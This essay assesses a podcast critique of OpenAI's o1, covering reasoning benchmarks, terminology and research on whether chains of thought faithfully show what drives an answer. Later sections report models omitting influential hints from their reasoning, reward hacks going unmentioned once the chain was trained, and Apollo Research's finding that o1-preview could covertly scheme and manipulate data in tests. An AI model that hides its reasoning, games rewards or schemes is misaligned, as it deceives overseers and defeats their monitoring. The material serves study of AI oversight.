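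Accuracy can also fall sharply on longer puzzles because a model that follows a procedure makes occasional slips. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all 7 moves of the three-disc puzzle more than 99% of the time, but all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle only about 36% of the time. The finding that models did no better when given the algorithm is stronger evidence for Apple's reading.

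Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He works for OpenAI and gave no figures, but later models' success with long proofs makes the improvement plausible. If the problem disappeared with GPT-5.5, though, earlier models may well have had it, so Apple's results could be a fair criticism of o1's generation but a poor guide to current models.

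### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has proposed that these models can succeed without reasoning in the usual sense, through what he calls "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that this lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, a model has trained on a vast number of worked examples, and its intermediate tokens add text to the input that makes a suitable continuation more likely, much as someone might mumble related words to jog their memory. It matters little whether the tokens make sense. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from experiments, finding that intermediate tokens improve performance without necessarily meaning anything to the reader.

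The hypothesis accounts for the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and so supply plenty of training examples. It also fits the Apple results, since a model would fail on sequences much longer than those it had learned to follow. Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon".

New proofs of open conjectures are harder to explain as retrieval, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written. Kambhampati can answer that the model combines steps it has seen before, which fits the mathematicians' complaints about credit. But people do this too, and if "retrieval" covers any new combination of old steps, it no longer differs clearly from reasoning. Kambhampati does not dismiss the results (he said "We are in wondrous times" of the unit-distance proof), and he does not regard the question as closed.

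### The argument about words

Kambhampati's position shows that the hosts' two arguments can be separated. He accepts that the models work. He and his colleagues decline to argue over whether the models reason as humans do, which they consider hard to define. They still want researchers to stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning traces", because the name encourages false confidence in the answers. They use "derivational trace" as a neutral alternative.

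Since the episode, Bender has developed her own version of this argument with Inie. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that words such as "reasoning" oversell a system and lead people to rely on it too much. They cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". This is better evidence than the hosts offered in 2024, but it concerns the term "artificial intelligence" rather than "reasoning", and it measures people's impressions rather than what they go on to buy or trust.

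In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) use the term "glosslighting" for when a company uses a familiar word for its everyday associations, then retreats to a narrow technical meaning when someone objects. The word can mislead people even if the company doesn't intend to deceive them. Hanna had noticed something similar in OpenAI's selective use of quotation marks, and the later guide has the same inconsistency. OpenAI puts "think" in quotation marks when explaining reasoning tokens, but elsewhere writes that at higher settings "the model thinks more completely".

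The complaint that such language devalues human reasoning is harder to assess. Bender told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that reducing human activity to its observable form, to claim that a model is as good as a person, devalues "what it means to be human". This is a fair objection to anyone who treats humanlike output as proof that a model has a mind like a person's, but not everyone who uses the word "reasoning" is necessarily doing that.

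Better words have proved hard to find. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence" and "undesirable output" for "hallucination", but their list of cognitive terms has no replacement for "reasoning". Bender's "synthetic text extruding machine" is hardly neutral, since it encourages listeners to think the output is worthless before they have looked at it. Willison was more relaxed about the word "reasoning" on the day o1 launched. He disliked it because it had no robust definition for language models, but thought it adequately conveyed the problem OpenAI was trying to solve.

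In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Quanta Magazine quotes the passage, as do Bender and Inie. McDermott wrote that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone can be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

OpenAI's announcement partly passes McDermott's test. The claim that "o1 generates G0034 tokens before it answers, and its exam scores rise with the number of tokens" is still interesting, and others can check it. The comparison "similar to how a human may think for a long time" fails, because OpenAI didn't show that the resemblance held. But McDermott's rule allowed a programmer to justify the name with evidence, while Bender rules this out by rejecting "thinking" because of the mechanism alone.

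## What the hidden chain of thought shows, and what OpenAI left undisclosed

Bender called OpenAI's explanation for hiding o1's chain of thought "just ridiculous". OpenAI wrote that a "faithful and legible" chain allows staff to "read the mind" of the model, and that they might one day check it for signs that the model was manipulating a user. A chain is faithful if it shows what actually produced the answer, and legible if people can read it. Training the chain to look acceptable might remove the signs of manipulation without stopping it, so OpenAI decided that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also did not want customers to see an "unaligned" chain, so it shows them a model-generated summary.

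The hosts mocked OpenAI's safety reason for hiding o1's raw chains of thought. Bender stopped reading just before the sentence that lists user experience and competitive advantage among the factors OpenAI weighed. OpenAI did not elaborate, but a rival with the raw chains could presumably train its own model on them. Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all still withhold raw chains, which fits the commercial motive at least as well as the safety one. When Bubeck told the magazine that OpenAI had "released the chain of thought" behind the unit-distance proof, he was referring to a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

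At the word "faithful", Bender interjected, "As opposed to just synthetic text that's been extruded?" OpenAI had presented faithfulness as an assumption at that point, so in a sense she was attacking a claim it had not made. Her suspicion was still reasonable, because earlier in the same post OpenAI had listed as an existing advantage that the chain "enables us to observe the model thinking in a legible way".

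Her contrast between faithful and synthetic text doesn't work, though. When a weather service's software generates the sentence "rain by noon", the sentence still reflects what the software computed. Whether o1's chain of thought is similarly informative depends on how the text relates to the model's computation, and researchers can test that in similar models.

### Company rules and human values

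OpenAI also wrote that building its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to "robustly teach human values and principles". The hosts looked at an example in which GPT-4o, asked for a historical essay on making poisons from household materials, described ways of making them. Given the same request, o1-preview generated a reminder in its chain of thought that OpenAI's policy disallows such content, then wrote an essay that kept more to history.

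Bender explained this without referring to values. OpenAI has made text from its policy document likely to appear among the reasoning tokens. That text then becomes part of the input for whatever the model generates next, which probably makes compliant text more likely. This is a good account of how such training could work. She added that OpenAI must either regard its policies as a fair statement of human values or be using them as a placeholder until somebody writes one. Hanna guessed the second, and called the hope of a consensus on values "nonsensical from the jump".

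The hosts read out two statements that are hard to reconcile, without remarking on the conflict. OpenAI wrote that it had integrated its policies into the chain of thought, and also that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain. OpenAI didn't explain in the post how both could be true, but perhaps it taught the model the rules and never penalised a chain for breaking them.

They also passed over the table of safety results, which is the best evidence in this part of the post. On a set of difficult harmful requests, including "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. On jailbreaks written by people, it rose from 77% to 96%. o1-preview also complied with slightly more of the harmless requests that merely look suspicious (93%, compared with 91% for GPT-4o), so its higher safety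 scores don't come from refusing everything.

o1-preview behaved differently, and that is a real improvement for anyone worried about poison recipes. But the tests score responses, and Bender's mechanism would produce the same scores, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model acquired values. A shop assistant with the refund policy taped to the till will follow it more often than one without, whether or not they agree with it. The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the chain of thought, since the two models differ in other ways.

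Bender's environmental objection is part of the same argument. She asked whether "expensively extruding more and more text" represents people's values well if most of them count preventing environmental ruin as a core value. More tokens do mean more computation, and OpenAI's headline mathematics score took a thousand attempts per problem. But the hosts gave no energy figures and OpenAI's graphs of computation were unnumbered, so neither source shows whether the environmental effect was large or trivial. The objection better supports the point that a company's list of rules leaves out things people care about.

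### Does the chain report what produced the answer?

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, some of them from GPQA, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary *Reasoning for No Reason*. One hint was that a Stanford professor had chosen option A, and another was that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, another model checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

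These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to learn how a model reasons by reading its chain of thought. However, the test was artificially easy in one respect, because a model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate work and so didn't need the chain of thought.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions with nothing planted in them. The second question in each pair reverses the first, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, usually denied that the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, correctly noting that they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In its chain of thought for the reversed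 question, the model could leave out the hemispheres and argue that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. On this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%, and R1 on 0.37%. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, was unfaithful on 13.49%. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model retrieves, which could look like unfaithfulness. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the argument in the chains changed without the biased changes of fact that such retrieval would produce.

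R1's chain therefore left out the influence 61% of the time in one study and was unfaithful 0.37% of the time in the other. Most of this gap arises because the researchers divided by different totals. Suppose a bias changes a model's answer on 10 questions out of 1,000, and the chain leaves out the bias in 7 of those 10. A researcher would report 70% if they counted only the affected answers, but 0.7% if they counted all the questions. Chen and colleagues counted only the affected answers. Arcuschin and colleagues did something closer to counting all the questions, and their strict thresholds lowered the figure further.

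Measured faithfulness also depends on the kind of influence being tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one preselected behaviour. Its own experiments looked for unfaithful chains without planting hints, and also found chains that contained nothing false but omitted an important part of the decision. In its review of earlier work, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the chain. There is probably no single rate of faithfulness for o1 or any other model.

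### Whether the words matter

Other experiments test whether the model needs the text to mean anything. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small language model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts. The model failed when it had to answer immediately. When the researchers put a row of dots between the question and the answer, it got every case right, and it reached 94% on a second task. The dots contain no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute.

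The small model learned this trick only with specially designed training examples, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots. Larger models now gain a little. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one kind of addition problem from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%.

A model can process dots in parallel, but dots cannot pass along the results of a long series of steps as written numbers can. Pfau and colleagues therefore don't expect dots to help with problems such as working out whether two points in a large network are connected, which a long enough chain of thought can solve. For long problems like this, the tokens in the chain have to carry information, even if a human reader might misinterpret it.

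*Beyond Semantics* tested misinterpretation more directly. Kambhampati's group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the step-by-step records of a standard search algorithm as chains of thought. They then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so each described the wrong maze. These models did about as well as the first models, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid chain, and reinforcement learning improved the answers without making the chains more valid. This is strong evidence that a chain can help for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning, but weaker evidence about o1, which OpenAI trained on far more than mazes and whose published chains are mostly ordinary English.

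Quanta Magazine cites work from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that in large models, 30% to 60% of the steps in a chain had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of them barely reduced accuracy. But an unnecessary step can still accurately record the reasoning. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, deleting the second sum wouldn't change the answer, but that sum is still a record of what they did.

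These results support Bender's distrust of the phrases "read the mind" and "thought process", but not the view that the chain of thought is meaningless. Some chains leave out what changed the answer, some contain steps that make no difference, and others record intermediate results that the model uses. A reader usually can't tell which kind a chain is from the text alone.

### Monitoring with an incomplete record

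OpenAI's plan doesn't require a complete record. An auditor who finds an email about hiding losses learns something important, even though most fraud never appears in an email, but finding no such email proves much less. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly consider chains of thought more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

The chain can also reveal what the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. These models acknowledged hints far more often than the two that Anthropic tested, which is another reason not to rely on one rate. Someone who read only the answers would have missed most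 of the influence. OpenAI's customers are in roughly that position, since they get the answer and a summary of the chain.

Later evidence supports OpenAI's worry about training the chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small run that directly trained the model's chain of thought. In that run, the share of "reward hacks" (high scores gained in ways the developers did not intend) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted to avoid this failure, so the hosts were wrong to dismiss its reason as ridiculous.

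It is a reason to leave the chain untrained, but hiding the chain needs a further reason. A company could publish untrained chains and accept the embarrassment. OpenAI might reply that customer complaints would soon create pressure to tidy the chains up, which is plausible. But that doesn't explain why independent researchers shouldn't see them, and competitive advantage is a better explanation.

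Monitoring also depends on the model reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning. If the report is right, more of the model's computation may happen without producing text that an overseer can read.

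### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

The hosts' complaints about disclosure hold up better than their complaints about monitoring. OpenAI published no research paper with the announcement, which also doesn't describe o1's training data.

OpenAI's post is also vague about the people who compared o1-preview's responses with GPT-4o's. OpenAI calls them "human trainers" and reports that they preferred o1-preview "by a large margin" for data analysis, programming and mathematics. It acknowledges that they did not prefer o1-preview for some language tasks. Hanna noticed that the post didn't explain what the chart's error bars represented or give the number of trainers. Both omissions make the results hard to interpret. If 60% of 100 independent votes favour a model, the usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the true figure could be an even split. With 1,000 votes, the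 margin is about three points. If a handful of people cast all the votes, the result may mostly reflect their tastes.

Bender was angriest about the scorecard of risk ratings at the top of the system card, which she called "such a mockery" of the dataset documentation that she and others had been asking for. That documentation would help outsiders assess disputed questions about o1, such as whether it had trained on problems similar to those in the exams used to test it. Hanna, who used to work at Google, said companies across the industry commonly reduced evaluations to opaque indices, and that Google had refused to disclose the details of its own because they were proprietary.

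Bender was too quick to treat the ratings as a distraction. A rating for biological weapons risk doesn't show where the data came from, but it is still worth having, just as patients want to know a pill's side effects as well as its ingredients. The hosts might have thought better of the card, or at least found sharper criticisms of it, if they had read past the scorecard.

OpenAI's post says that the card contains detailed results from its safety tests and from "red-teaming", in which people try to make a model misbehave. It also mentions "interesting instances of reward hacking". Two outside organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities also contributed, and the forum post *OpenAI o1* quotes their findings. One of them, METR, "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the time it had with them. This would have helped Bender, who was mocking OpenAI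 for putting a lot of effort into testing autonomy only to report it as "low".

Apollo Research, the other organisation, believed that o1-preview had the basic capabilities for "simple in-context scheming", meaning that it could covertly pursue a goal its developers did not want. In some tests, o1-preview manipulated data to make a misaligned action look more acceptable to its supposed developers. Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave, so the tests measured whether it could scheme, not how often it would do so unprompted. Even so, the document the hosts declined to read contained test results on deception closely related to the manipulation of users, which Bender had just dismissed as one of the "AI safety bugbears".
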